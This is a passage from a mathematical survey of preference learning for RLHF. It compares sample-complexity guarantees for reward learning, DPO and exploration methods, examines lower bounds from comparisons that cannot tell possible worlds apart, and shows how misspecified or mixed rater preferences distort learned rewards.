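Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, prove that reward learning and DPO both reach the best penalised value with unlimited data, if the reward and policy classes contain the true reward and the best penalised policy. For limited data, they construct a task in which only k of d features matter. With n comparisons, reward learning can exploit this sparsity and has an error of order √(k log d/n), while DPO's error is at least of order d/n. Since d/n falls faster, these bounds no longer separate the two methods once n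 exceeds roughly d²/(k log d), which is about 14,000 comparisons for d = 1,000 and k = 10, ignoring constants.

### Coverage that the learner creates

With a fixed dataset, coverage is an assumption. A learner that chooses its comparisons can produce it. Das and colleagues prove that APO, which always asks about the pair with the widest confidence interval, has a loss in the worst context of order

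B^(3/2) · d · √(κ/n),

up to logarithms, with κ = 1/γ as before.

The final policy chooses the response that scores highest under the average of the estimates θ̂_t from all rounds of learning. Let z be the feature difference between the best response and the chosen one. By the basic step, the policy's loss in any context is at most the average over rounds of the product of z's width and the estimation error. The learner doesn't know z during learning, but in each round it asks about the widest of all pairs, so z is no wider than that pair. It is then enough to show that the selected pairs are narrow on average.

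Only a limited number of questions can concern wide pairs, because each one multiplies the determinant of the curvature matrix by a factor well above 1. That determinant cannot grow faster than about (n/d)^d, so its logarithm is at most of order d log n. The squared widths therefore sum to at most about κd log n over all rounds, and the average width is at most about √(κd log n/n). The estimation error contributes the other factor of √d.

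The √(d/n) rate of Zhu and colleagues must be multiplied by a coverage factor. If the comparisons have unit length and spread evenly over d directions, that factor is √d for a unit vector, and the result matches APO's rate of d/√n. APO improves the dependence on the reward range from κ to √κ and needs no assumption about coverage. Its guarantee is still far from practical. With d = 1,000 and κ = 150, and ignoring constants, logarithms and the factor in B, the bound falls to 0.1 only after 15 billion labels.

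The method of Schlaginhaufen and colleagues draws random reward functions instead of searching for the widest pair. The average value gap of its final policy is at most of order √(κd³/n), up to logarithmic factors. The proof shows that each draw has at least a constant probability of being optimistic enough to replace the widest pair. The bound is √d times larger than APO's because the draws come from a distribution √d times wider than the confidence set. The method also needs a solver that can find a nearly optimal policy for any reward function.

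The guarantee for the final policy applies only to the version that explores without regard to quality, so its policies may be very poor during learning. A second version centres the draws on the current estimate and keeps the total loss during learning to order √(κd³n), but it has no separate guarantee for its last policy. Whether one algorithm can guarantee both is an open question. A third version collects its comparisons in order d log n batches, so raters can label thousands of pairs in parallel, and its bound on total loss is larger only by a constant factor.

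### Greedy sampling with a KL penalty

The *cumulative regret* is the sum of the losses of all policies used during learning. In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove that, for the penalised objective, a simple learner's cumulative regret grows logarithmically, which is much slower than √n. In each round, the learner compares a response from its current policy with one from the base policy, refits the reward, and adopts the policy π_λ for the new proxy. It adds no bonus or penalty for uncertainty.

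The slow growth comes from the shape of the penalised objective. In any context, a policy's penalised loss equals 1/λ times its KL divergence from the best penalised policy, a form also used by Shi and colleagues. When the reward errors are small, this is approximately λ/2 times the variance of the errors over the policy's responses, so the loss scales with the square of the error. On the easy prompts of the running example with λ = 1, an error of 0.2 in the reward difference gives a loss of about 0.004, and an error of 0.1 gives about 0.001. The squared error after t comparisons falls like 1/t, so the total loss over n rounds grows like log n. For a policy that always gives the top-scoring response, the worst-case loss is proportional to the error itself, which falls like 1/√t, so the total grows like √n.

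The penalty also takes care of coverage. Wu and colleagues assume rewards between 0 and 1, so the weight exp(λ r̂) lies between 1 and e^λ, and no candidate policy gives a response more than e^λ times as often as the base policy does. Responses from the base policy therefore cover every candidate, up to that factor. The regret bound is of order

e^λ · d_E · log(Nn/δ),

where N is the number of candidate reward functions and d_E is the *eluder dimension*. It measures how often a new comparison can differ substantially from what the earlier ones determined. For linear rewards it is about d, apart from a logarithm.

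The factor e^λ is 2.7 at λ = 1 and 22,000 at λ = 10. Ignoring other factors, e^λ log n at λ = 10 falls below √n only after more than 300 billion comparisons. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) cites values of 1/λ around 0.01 to 0.02 as the best for OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3. These values correspond to a λ of 50 to 100, and e^50 is 5 × 10²¹. In simulations with six responses, Wu and colleagues found that the greedy learner had only slightly more regret than optimistic methods, but they set λ = 1, where the exponential factor has little effect.

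Wu and colleagues prove a similar result for a fixed dataset, this time with explicit constants. The penalised loss is at most ε once the number of comparisons reaches

6λ · e^(2λ+1) · C_0 · log(N/δ)/ε.

The coverage coefficient C_0 is the largest ratio between how often the base policy would produce a pair of responses and how often the dataset contains it. It equals 1 if the data come from the base policy. With 1,000 candidate reward functions, δ = 0.05, ε = 0.01 and C_0 = 1, the theorem requires about 120,000 comparisons at λ = 1 and 1.8 billion at λ = 5.

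This is consistent with the four-response example. In that example, the dataset never contains a4, so C_0 is infinite if the base policy gives all four responses.

### Rewards with a wide range

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no response in the logistic model beats another more than 73% of the time. Li and Yan show that when the range R of allowed rewards is wider, several published exploration methods can waste a number of comparisons that grows exponentially with R.

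These methods are optimistic, meaning that among the reward functions that explain the labels well, they favour the one with the largest gain over a fixed comparison policy. In one of Li and Yan's examples, the true rewards of a0, a1 and a2 are 1, 0 and 0, and the comparison policy mostly gives a0. The estimated gain over this policy is largest when a0 has a low estimated reward, so the methods treat a0 as bad until some label indicates otherwise. One of the methods draws both responses from its current policy, which then almost never gives a0, so it keeps comparing a1 with a2 and learns nothing about how either compares with a0. With probability at least 0.16, it loses at least half a unit of penalised value in every round after the first, up to round e^(λR)/2. For λR = 20, that is about 240 million rounds.

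Drawing one of the two responses from the base policy does not always fix this problem, as Li and Yan's second example shows. Two good responses have rewards R and R − 2, and the base policy nearly always gives a third response with reward 0. Both good responses beat the third almost every time, so the labels do not show which of them is better. Wu and colleagues' greedy learner also draws its second response from the base policy, but they restrict rewards to between 0 and 1, which rules out this example.

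Li and Yan's own method compares a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy. As the policies improve, so do the opponents, and the comparisons stay informative. The penalised regret grows like

n^((λ+1)/(2λ+1)),

multiplied by a polynomial in R and the number of responses. A further factor depends on how far the base policy departs from the raters' preferences. The exponent is 2/3 at λ = 1 and 0.502 at λ = 100. Li and Yan conjecture that removing the exponential factors always requires a rate slower than √n when there is a penalty.

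Without the penalty, the regret is of order √n with a factor of about R^(3/2). Li and Yan's result shows that, at least with a single prompt and finitely many responses, one can avoid the factor √κ, which grows exponentially with the reward range. Das and colleagues believe this factor is unavoidable when one measures loss in rewards rather than in win probabilities. Measuring how far a bad response lies below a good one takes exponentially many labels, but a learner that only needs to find the best response can compare the good ones with each other.

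The proof covers only that setting, and the bound grows with the square of the number of responses. Language models can produce so many different texts that the bound is useless for them until someone extends it to rewards with shared features.

### Comparing the guarantees

The table leaves out logarithms and constants, except where the logarithm is the main term. Here n is the number of comparisons.

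| Result | Source of the comparisons | Quantity bounded | Rate | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, plain fit | Fixed list | Average value gap | At least 0.1 for every n in the worst case | Linear reward; data cover the best policy |
| Zhu and colleagues, lower confidence bound | Fixed list | Average value gap | κ · coverage factor · √(d/n) | Linear reward; data cover the best policy |
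| Nika and colleagues | Fixed list | Average value gap | KL(π^w ‖ π_0)/λ + √(d/n) | Linear reward between 0 and 1; data cover all directions |
| Das and colleagues | Widest pair in any context | Loss in the worst context | d · √(κ/n) | Linear reward; free choice of context and responses |
| Schlaginhaufen and colleagues | Policies for random reward draws | Average value gap of the final policy | √(κd³/n) | Linear reward; solver for any given reward |
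| Wu and colleagues, offline | Fixed list | KL-penalised loss | λe^(2λ)/n | Finite reward class, rewards between 0 and 1; data cover the base policy |
| Wu and colleagues, online | Current against base policy | KL-penalised regret, summed over n rounds | e^λ · log n | Finite reward class, rewards between 0 and 1 |
| Li and Yan | Current against previous policy | KL-penalised regret, summed over n rounds | n^((λ+1)/(2λ+1)) | Single prompt; finitely many responses |

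A bound on the loss in the worst context also bounds the average loss, but a bound on the average can allow a much larger loss in a single context when there are many, as in the earlier example with 1,000. Dividing the summed regret by n gives the average loss per round, which is also the expected loss of a policy picked at random from those used during learning.

A small penalised loss gives only a weak bound on the plain value gap unless λ is large. If the base policy gives the best response once in a million tries, guaranteeing a plain value gap of about 0.1 this way requires a λ of about 138 to make KL(π^w ‖ π_0)/λ small enough. The factor e^λ in the logarithmic bound is then about 10⁶⁰. So the fast rates are useful to someone who wants to stay near the base policy anyway, while the rates of order 1/√n are the relevant ones for someone who wants the best response.

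## Possible worlds that the comparisons cannot tell apart

Every guarantee in the previous section assumes that raters choose according to the logistic model with the true reward. Worlds with similar labels then have similar rewards, so mistaking one for the other does little harm. Without this assumption, worlds with the same labels can have very different rewards, as worlds + and − of the running example do.

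To prove that no learner can do well in every possible world, one looks for two worlds that produce similar labels but need different policies. Statisticians call this the two-point method and credit it to Lucien Le Cam. *Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam with Interaction* (Chen, Foster and colleagues, 2024) describes the *minimax* criterion behind it, which is the best worst-case performance any learner can achieve across the possible worlds. A learner that always gives the full answer loses nothing in world +, so a theorem can prove only that no learner does well in both worlds, not that every learner fails in world +.

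### Two worlds with the same labels

In the running example, raters prefer the full answer a1 on 60% of hard comparisons in both worlds. Let q be the average probability that the learner's final policy gives a1 on hard prompts. The policy loses 0.05 × 10 × (1 − q) = 0.5(1 − q) in world + and 0.5q in world −. q can depend on the labels, but the labels have the same distribution in both worlds, so q has the same expected value in both. The two expected losses therefore sum to 0.5, and the larger one is at least 0.25.

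A policy that gives each response half the time on hard prompts loses 0.25 in both worlds. One that maximises the proxy always gives a1, because the fitted advantage of 0.41 is positive. It loses nothing in world + and 0.5 in world −. More labels do not help anyone choose between these policies, because each label is equally probable in both worlds. Someone who started out thinking world + nine times as likely as world − should still think so after a million labels.

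Checking how well the logistic model fits would not reveal the problem either. With only two responses per prompt, a reward difference of 0.41 reproduces a 60% majority exactly, so the labels follow a logistic model whose reward differs from the true one.

Different possible worlds can produce the same comparisons when raters see only part of what matters. For example, someone comparing two answers about a drug dose may judge them by how thorough they look, and an answer with the wrong dose can look just as thorough as one with the right dose.

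### When the labels differ

Now suppose that raters prefer a1 on 60% of hard comparisons in world + and on 40% in world −, while the true rewards stay at 10 and −10. Each hard label is now evidence about which world the learner is in. How much must the learner still lose after a given number of hard labels?

Let P_+ and P_− be the distributions of the *transcript* in the two worlds, meaning the full record of contexts, questions and labels. The probability of a transcript is a product of three kinds of factor: the probability of each context, the probability that the learner asks a particular question given the past, and the probability of the label given the question. Only the label probabilities depend on the world, so everything else cancels in the ratio P_+/P_−. This gives the chain rule

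KL(P_+ ‖ P_−) = E_+[ Σ_i KL(label i in world + ‖ label i in world −) ],

where E_+ is the average over transcripts in world +. Easy labels contribute zero because they have the same distribution in both worlds. If a1 wins a hard comparison with probability 1/2 + ε in world + and 1/2 − ε in world −, each hard label contributes

κ(ε) = 2ε · ln((1 + 2ε)/(1 − 2ε)) = 4ε · atanh(2ε).

For small ε, κ(ε) is about 8ε², and for ε = 0.1 it is 0.081. If N is the number of hard labels in the transcript, the divergence is κ(ε) · E_+[N].

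Chen and colleagues note that information is harder to quantify when the learner's decisions determine which data it gets. Here those decisions matter only through E_+[N], the expected number of hard labels. *Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization from Noisy Comparisons* (2026) uses the same chain rule for a learner that searches for the minimum of a function by comparing points. With a larger constant, its bound also covers learners that choose when to stop, as long as the expected number of comparisons stays within the budget.

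The next ingredient is an inequality that Jean Bretagnolle and Catherine Huber published in 1979. For any event A,

P_+(A) + P_−(not A) ≥ ½ · exp(−KL(P_+ ‖ P_−)).

Let A be the event that the learner guesses world −, so that the left side is the sum of the learner's error probabilities in the two worlds. Each transcript leads to a single guess, which is wrong in the other world, so the sum is at least the overlap of the two distributions, Σ min(P_+, P_−). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the overlap is at least ½(Σ √(P_+P_−))², which by Jensen's inequality is at least the right side above.

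To turn error probabilities into lost value, let γ be the average true value a policy loses by treating every hard prompt as if the other world were the actual one. In the example, γ = 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. A policy that gives a1 with probability q on hard prompts has the same expected loss as one that guesses world + with probability q and acts on the guess. Its expected losses in the two worlds therefore sum to at least (γ/2) · exp(−KL), and the larger is at least half of that:

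max_w E[V_w(π^w) − V_w(π̂)] ≥ (γ/4) · exp(−κ(ε) · E_+[N]).

### How many contexts the bound requires

Theorem 1 of Gaikwad combines this argument with a limit on N. If n contexts arrive at random, a share α of them is hard, and the learner asks at most one question about each, it collects at most nα hard labels on average. In at least one world, the expected value gap is then at least

(γ/4) · exp(−nακ(ε)).

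This bounds the value gap only if γ is an average over all contexts, as above. The abstract describes γ as how much the true objectives disagree on the problematic contexts, and under that definition the formula needs another factor of α in front. The difference matters when those contexts are rare. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, as in Gaikwad's formal model, getting 5% of contexts wrong can reduce value by at most 0.05.

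With α = 0.05, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, as in the example, the bound starts at 0.125 and falls by about 0.4% with each context. It stays above 0.01 until about 623 contexts have arrived, of which about 31 are hard. Setting the bound equal to a target gap g and solving for n gives

n = ln(γ/(4g)) / (ακ(ε)) ≈ ln(γ/(4g)) / (8αε²).

The table keeps γ at 0.5 and varies the other quantities.

| Share of hard contexts α | ε | Target gap g | Contexts until the bound reaches g |
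|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 623 |
| 5% | 0.1 | 0.001 | 1,191 |
| 5% | 0.1 | 0.000001 | 2,894 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.01 | 2,517 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 3,115 |

Halving ε roughly quadruples the number of contexts, and making hard contexts five times rarer multiplies it by five. Making the target ten thousand times stricter multiplies it by less than five.

These are lower bounds, and the true requirements are somewhat higher. A learner with honest 60% labels does best by following the majority on hard prompts, and it then needs about 100 hard labels, or 2,000 contexts, to reduce its expected loss to 0.01. The bound is also loose at the start, where it gives 0.125 although a learner without any labels must lose 0.25 in one of the worlds. For roughly the first 400 contexts, Pinsker's inequality gives a better bound because it replaces ½ · exp(−KL) with 1 − √(KL/2). That expression reaches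 zero at a divergence of 2 and gives no useful bound beyond that point.

The n in the theorem has to count contexts offered, not labels collected. Gaikwad's learner may decline contexts, and questions about drug doses are easy to recognise, so it can use all its labels on hard prompts. With n labels, the bound for this learner becomes (γ/4) · exp(−nκ(ε)), without the factor α, and reaches 0.01 after 31 labels. If the learner collected 623 labels on hard prompts and followed the majority, it would pick the wrong response in fewer than one in a million runs. Rare contexts make the learner wait longer but don't require extra labels, and the wait matters little to a company with a log of millions of prompts.

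### The claim of exponentially many samples

The abstract says that any learning algorithm "needs exponentially many samples" to distinguish the two worlds, and gives the number as exp(nαε²). This does not follow from the theorem, where n is the number of samples and the exponential describes how fast the lower bound on the loss shrinks as n grows. The number of samples needed to reach a fixed target loss grows like 1/(αε²) and depends only logarithmically on the target. An exponentially shrinking lower bound suggests that the problem gets easier quickly, or at least that this proof cannot show otherwise.

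The abstract contrasts the exponential figure with O(1/(αε²)) queries for a learner that has a *calibration oracle*, which reveals where the labels are unreliable. But the theorem requires the same order of queries for a learner without the oracle, apart from the logarithm. So the two results together don't show that the oracle saves an exponential number of queries.

The lower bound applies even to a learner given a full description of both worlds, including which contexts are hard and how raters behave there. The learner lacks only the one bit that identifies the actual world, so the proof could hardly show the effect of not knowing where to look. Not knowing this may well increase the number of comparisons needed, but proving that requires many possible worlds, with the unreliable labels in different places or the right answers in different combinations.

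Assouad's lemma is a standard tool for this. In *Pointwise or Pairwise*, Lee and colleagues give each context its own unknown sign, which determines which of two responses is better. Every combination of signs is a possible world. If the labels leave the signs sufficiently uncertain, the losses from each context add up, and in some world the learner's expected regret is at least a quarter of the largest regret any policy could have. One group of contexts in their construction accounts for the loss from limited data, and another for the loss from a reward class that cannot represent the true reward. The second loss is of the same order as the error the class is allowed to have.

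By the same reasoning, the running example could become harder. Suppose the hard prompts fall into 50 equally common kinds, and knowing whether the full answer is better for one kind doesn't help predict whether it is better for another. Each kind then makes up 0.1% of all contexts, and the bound reaches 0.01 only after about 31,000 contexts instead of 623. The number of contexts needed grows in proportion to the number of kinds. It would grow exponentially only if the number of unrelated kinds did, for example if each combination of many features had its own right answer.

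Two-world bounds can be too low in other problems too. Chen and colleagues give the example of linear bandits, where a learner chooses among options whose average reward is linear in d features. Finding an option within ε of the best takes on the order of d²/ε² rounds, where ε is now the target accuracy. The interactive version of the two-point method gives a lower bound of only about d/ε², because it accounts for the difficulty of exploring but not of estimating many unknown weights at once.

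### Honest noise or misleading labels

The formula in Gaikwad's theorem also depends on how raters behave on hard contexts, where the model and the proof are inconsistent. Read literally, the model says that labels favour the truly better response with probability 1/2 + ε in world + and 1/2 − ε in world −. With ε = 0.1, raters are right 60% of the time in world + and 40% of the time in world −. The better response is a1 in world + and a0 in world −, so raters prefer a1 in 60% of hard comparisons in both worlds, and the labels have the same distribution.

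Under this reading, the divergence between the transcripts is zero for every n, so the exponential factor should not appear. In the running example, which has these labels, the gap in the worse world never falls below 0.25.

The proof instead compares a coin that lands on a1 with probability 1/2 + ε with one that lands on a1 with probability 1/2 − ε. With ε = 0.1, these coins match the labels of raters who are right 60% of the time in both worlds. The majority of their labels is eventually right, so a learner only needs enough comparisons. The theorem's formula is correct for these raters, but it does not describe systematically wrong feedback.

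The table lists four ways in which raters might behave on hard prompts.

| Raters on hard prompts | Prefer a1 in world + | Prefer a1 in world − | KL per label | Do more labels close the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually right in both worlds | 60% | 40% | 0.081 | Yes |
| Usually wrong in both worlds | 40% | 60% | 0.081 | Yes, if the learner knows to reverse them |
| Usually right in +, usually wrong in − | 60% | 60% | 0 | No |
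| The same, but slightly less often wrong in − | 60% | 59% | 0.0002 | Yes, slowly |

Raters who are wrong in both worlds are as informative as honest ones, provided the learner knows that they are wrong. An earlier version of Gaikwad's paper uses such raters and calls their preferences "anti-informative". If the learner doesn't know whether the raters are honest, it cannot tell from the comparisons whether a 60% majority for a1 comes from honest raters in world + or misleading raters in world −. A possible world, as defined at the start, includes a labelling rule as well as a reward function because fixing the labelling rule in advance can make a problem look solvable when it isn't.

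In the last row of the table, information is scarce. A learner can eventually use the difference of one percentage point to distinguish the worlds, but the bound reaches 0.01 only after about 12,000 hard labels, or roughly 240,000 contexts. With a budget of 5,000 labels, a learner could barely distinguish this case from identical labels. The two cases need different remedies. If information is scarce, a larger budget or better-chosen comparisons will help, as they would in the coverage lower bound of the previous section, where too few comparisons involved one response. If the labels are identical, the reward is *non-identifiable*, and a larger budget only gives more precise information about the raters. The learner then needs an observation whose distribution differs between the worlds, such as a judgement from someone who can check the dose.

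### The versions of the paper

Gaikwad posted three versions of the paper between 4 and 15 September 2025. An earlier version reports experiments, which it describes as small, with several training methods including RLHF and DPO, and concludes that the gap grew with optimisation strength in all of them. The last version describes an experimental protocol and contains placeholders for figures but no results, so its support comes from its theorems.

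The theorem also changed. In one earlier version, the two responses on hard contexts have rewards 1/2 + γ and 1/2 − γ, and the theorem gives a lower bound of γ/5 on every learner's loss when the number of queries is below a constant divided by αε². But choosing the wrong response on every hard context loses only 2αγ on average, which at α = 0.05 is γ/10, half the stated bound. The proof reaches γ/5 by letting an adversary choose α, which must be above 0.2, even though the theorem has already fixed α.

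A lemma in the same version sets the lower bound on the error probability in the worse world too high. It gives ½ · exp(−KL), twice the bound from the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality. For a single label that honest raters get right 60% of the time, the lemma implies an error probability of at least 46%, but a learner that trusts the label is wrong only 40% of the time. The γ/4 in the last version corrects this, and κ(ε) replaces an earlier bound of 8ε² that was slightly too small. No reply or published critique seems to have appeared.

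### Correct labels that hide the stakes

Comparisons can fail to identify true value even when every label is correct. Suppose raters always pick the better response, which is the full answer on easy prompts and the cautious one on hard prompts. On an easy prompt, the full answer is worth 1 more than the cautious one. On a hard prompt, it is worth 1 less in a "mild" world and 100 less in a "severe" one. Both worlds produce the same labels.

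A policy that can choose separately for each prompt needs only the order of the responses, so it loses no value. But suppose the policy cannot tell hard prompts from easy ones and has to treat them alike. Always giving the full answer then has a true value of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 in the mild world and 0.95 − 5 = −4.05 in the severe one, while always giving the cautious answer has a value of 0 in both. A policy that gives the full answer with probability q falls short of the best such policy by 0.90(1 − q) in the mild world and by 4.05q in the severe one. Whatever q is, one of these losses is at least about 0.74.

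Noise in the raters' choices would help here, because how often they choose the lower-reward answer depends on the size of the reward difference. If the raters followed the logistic model with the true reward, they would prefer the cautious answer on 73% of hard comparisons in the mild world and almost always in the severe one. A single vote for the full answer on a hard prompt would therefore nearly rule out the severe world, while ten votes in a row for the cautious answer would happen only 4% of the time in the mild world.

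## What the proxy learns when labels do not follow the logistic model

Under the logistic model, preferences on some pairs determine preferences on others. If raters prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, both reward differences are about 1, so they should prefer A to C with probability σ(2), or about 88%. Real raters may not behave this way. When no reward function reproduces their choices, maximum likelihood still returns a proxy, but it depends on which pairs the learner selected.

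### The closest logistic model

Let p(a ≻ b) be the actual probability that raters prefer a to b, and let ρ(a, b) be the share of comparisons between these two responses. With unlimited labels, the fit minimises

Σ ρ(a, b) · KL( p(a ≻ b) ‖ σ(r(a) − r(b)) ),

where the sum runs over the compared pairs. The minimiser is the logistic model closest to the labels. If some reward function makes every term zero, it minimises the sum whatever the shares are, so the choice of pairs affects only how quickly the learner finds it. If none does, a better fit on one pair means a worse fit on another, and the shares determine the compromise.

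Setting the slope to zero gives one condition for each response a:

Σ_b ρ(a, b) · [ p(a ≻ b) − σ(r̂(a) − r̂(b)) ] = 0.

The fitted model therefore matches each response's average win rate against the opponents it actually met. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* for comparisons of two responses drawn independently from one policy π. Their Theorem 2 builds on this result to show that if the best logistic model under π mispredicts any pair, then fitting under some other policy π′, which produces the same set of responses in different proportions, gives different reward differences.

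Suppose the model fitted under π mispredicts how often a beats b, and π′ produces b more often than π does. The model matches a's average win rate against π. The mispredicted pair counts for more against π′, so the model no longer matches a's average win rate there. A model fitted under π′ has to match it, so the two fits differ.

### A cycle of preferences

Suppose raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 70% of the time. This could happen if raters judge each pair by its most noticeable difference, which is accuracy for A and B, clarity for B and C, and length for C and A. The table gives the fitted rewards for several ways of choosing the pairs.

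| Comparisons | r̂(A) | r̂(B) | r̂(C) | Predicted chance that A beats C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three pairs equally | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 45% A–B, 45% B–C, 10% C–A | 0.44 | 0 | −0.44 | 71% |
| Only A–B and B–C | 0.85 | 0 | −0.85 | 84% |
| Only B–C and C–A | −0.85 | 0.85 | 0 | 30% |
| Only C–A and A–B | 0 | −0.85 | 0.85 | 30% |

Each response wins 70% of the time against one opponent and 30% against the other, so if all pairs are sampled equally, all three have the same average win rate and get the same reward. If the learner compares only A with B and B with C, the fitted reward drops by ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85 from A to B and again from B to C. The fit then predicts that A beats C 84% of the time, but the true rate is 30%. It matches the win rates of both compared pairs exactly, so more labels on those pairs would not reveal the error. Leaving out a different pair gives a different response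 the highest reward.

Majority preferences can form a cycle even when every rater is consistent. In an example by Munos and colleagues, three raters rank the responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. When the three majorities in a cycle are equal, consistent raters can produce majorities of at most two thirds, so a cycle with 70% majorities requires some raters who change their criterion from pair to pair.

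*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives an exact test for whether any reward function fits. The test converts each win rate p to its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and adds these up around every closed loop of compared pairs. A reward function reproduces all the win rates if and only if every sum is zero. In the 70% cycle the sum is 3 × 0.847 = 2.54, so no reward function fits. The two-pair designs in the table fit perfectly because their pairs form no loop, so there are no sums to check.

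Xing applied the test to votes from Chatbot Arena, keeping 15,001 decisive votes on 74 pairs of language models. Cycles accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where the logistic model held. Fewer than 1% of the simulations produced a share that large. Counting ties as half a win weakened the result to p = 0.06. After a rough correction for noise, the best logistic fit loses about 0.0013 bits per vote, which corresponds to a typical error of two percentage points in a win rate near 50%. This misfit is small, but each win rate pools an average of about 200 votes across many prompts, which can hide larger cycles among the responses to a single prompt.

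### Adaptive selection changes the target

An adaptive learner sets the shares ρ itself, so under misspecification its selection rule helps determine both what the proxy converges to and how fast. Another example by Xing illustrates this with responses A, B and C, whose true rewards are 2, 1 and 0. Most raters prefer the better response in every pair, but they notice some differences more easily than others. In one version, they prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time.

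With equal sampling, B wins 64% of its comparisons and A wins 60%, so the fit ranks B above A although most raters prefer A. If the learner continues from this fit with entropy sampling, it keeps comparing A and B, whose fitted rewards are closest, and the fit eventually puts A ahead by 0.4. If it uses the maximum-difference rule instead, it keeps comparing B and C, and the fit ends with B ahead of A by 0.5. Both learners have the same raters and unlimited labels, but the first chooses A, the best response, and the second chooses B, which has 1 unit less true reward.

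According to *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026), Chatbot Arena's published method also selects pairs of models by active sampling and then ranks the models by logistic scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) lists unbiased sampling of comparisons among the assumptions behind such scores. This assumption is stricter than necessary if the logistic model holds, because unequal sampling then changes only the precision of each score, but it matters when the logistic model fails.

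*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) removes the dependence on the selection rule by dividing each label's contribution by the platform's probability of choosing that pair. A pair chosen 10% of the time gets a weight of 10, and one chosen 45% of the time gets a weight of 2.2. In expectation, every pair then counts equally, and the second design in the cycle table would return three equal rewards. The paper's confidence intervals remain valid for this equal-weight target even when the logistic model is wrong and the choice of pairs depends on earlier votes.

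The method needs a selection rule with some randomness. A rule that always selects the highest-scoring pair gives every other pair a probability of zero, and weighting cannot replace the missing comparisons. Rarely selected pairs also get large weights, which makes the estimate noisier. A fixed target may still be a poor one. In Xing's example, equal weights put B above A.

### Raters who want different things

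Suppose 60% of raters favour A by 2 units of reward and 40% favour B by 4. Each rater follows the logistic model, so the share of labels that favour A is

0.6 · σ(2) + 0.4 · σ(−4) = 0.528 + 0.007 ≈ 54%.

The fit gives A an advantage of 0.14, so a policy that maximises the proxy always chooses A. But B's average reward is higher by 0.4 · 4 − 0.6 · 2 = 0.4. The labels understate how strongly the minority prefers B because the sigmoid flattens out. Someone who favours B by 4 votes for it 98% of the time, and someone who favours it by 40 votes for it only slightly more often.

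Noisier raters would give a better answer here. If every reward difference were a tenth as large relative to the noise, the sigmoid would be nearly straight over the relevant range, and 51% of labels would favour B. With only two responses, the fit matches the 54% exactly, so this is another case in which different worlds produce identical labels. With three or more, usually no single reward function fits the labels from a mixture of logistic raters, and the learned reward again depends on how pairs are sampled.

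Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, treat such mixtures as a case of *hidden context*, information that affects the raters' choices but that the reward model never receives, such as the rater's identity, instructions or mood. They prove that if the learner samples pairs uniformly, the fitted reward ranks responses by their *Borda count*, the average probability of being preferred to another response. The name comes from a voting rule that scores candidates by how many others each voter ranks below them.

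The result holds because each response's predicted win rate equals its actual one. When all responses face the same opponents, a response with a higher fitted reward has a higher predicted win rate, and therefore a higher actual win rate. If some responses appear more often as opponents, wins against them count for more, and the ranking can change.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that ranking by Borda count agrees with ranking by average reward if the hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every response, and a mild technical condition holds. The two rankings can disagree when a choice matters much more to some users than to others. In their example, most users of a college-admissions chatbot come from high-income families and would prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on users' comparisons teaches the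 chatbot to leave the grant out, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need the money. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no deterministic method can always recover the order of average rewards from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data.

The same failure can occur without any raters. *AnyRank* (2026), a paper on evaluating robot policies, gives a synthetic example in which one policy earns 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, while another always earns 0.85. The first wins 70% of their direct comparisons, so the logistic fit ranks it higher even though its average is 0.15 lower, and more data makes this wrong ranking look more certain.

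Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of hidden context on the HH dataset, in which raters judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. A reward model trained on both kinds of pairs has no input indicating which criterion the raters used. The researchers measured how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on *jailbreak* prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving.

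| Training labels | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

They then trained models that predict a distribution of rewards for each response instead of a single number. In one version, the response text explained 0.89 and 0.77 of the variation for the separate datasets but only 0.53 for the mixture, so the conflict was detectable without giving the model the criteria. Scoring responses by the bottom 1% of the predicted distribution cut the preference for harmful answers to 13.4% in the best version, with 66.2% accuracy on helpfulness. This rule is deliberately cautious and does not recover average reward any better.

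Raters who agree on what is better can also differ in how reliably they judge it. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. The same difference in angle had six times as much effect on one participant's log-odds as on another's. If every pair gets the same mix of raters and all responses face the same opponents, pooling the labels distorts the size of the reward differences but keeps the order. If careful raters label some pairs and careless raters label others, pooling can reverse the order, as with A and B above.

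### How much average reward a mixed population can cost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how bad the result can get when every rater follows a personal logistic model. They measure *distortion*, the highest average reward any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the average reward of the policy that the method produces. Each rater's rewards lie between 0 and R. (They write the range as β and scale utilities to lie between 0 and 1.)

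Some distortion is unavoidable. If each rater answers one question, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(R/2) · (1 + e^(−R)) / (1 − e^(−R))

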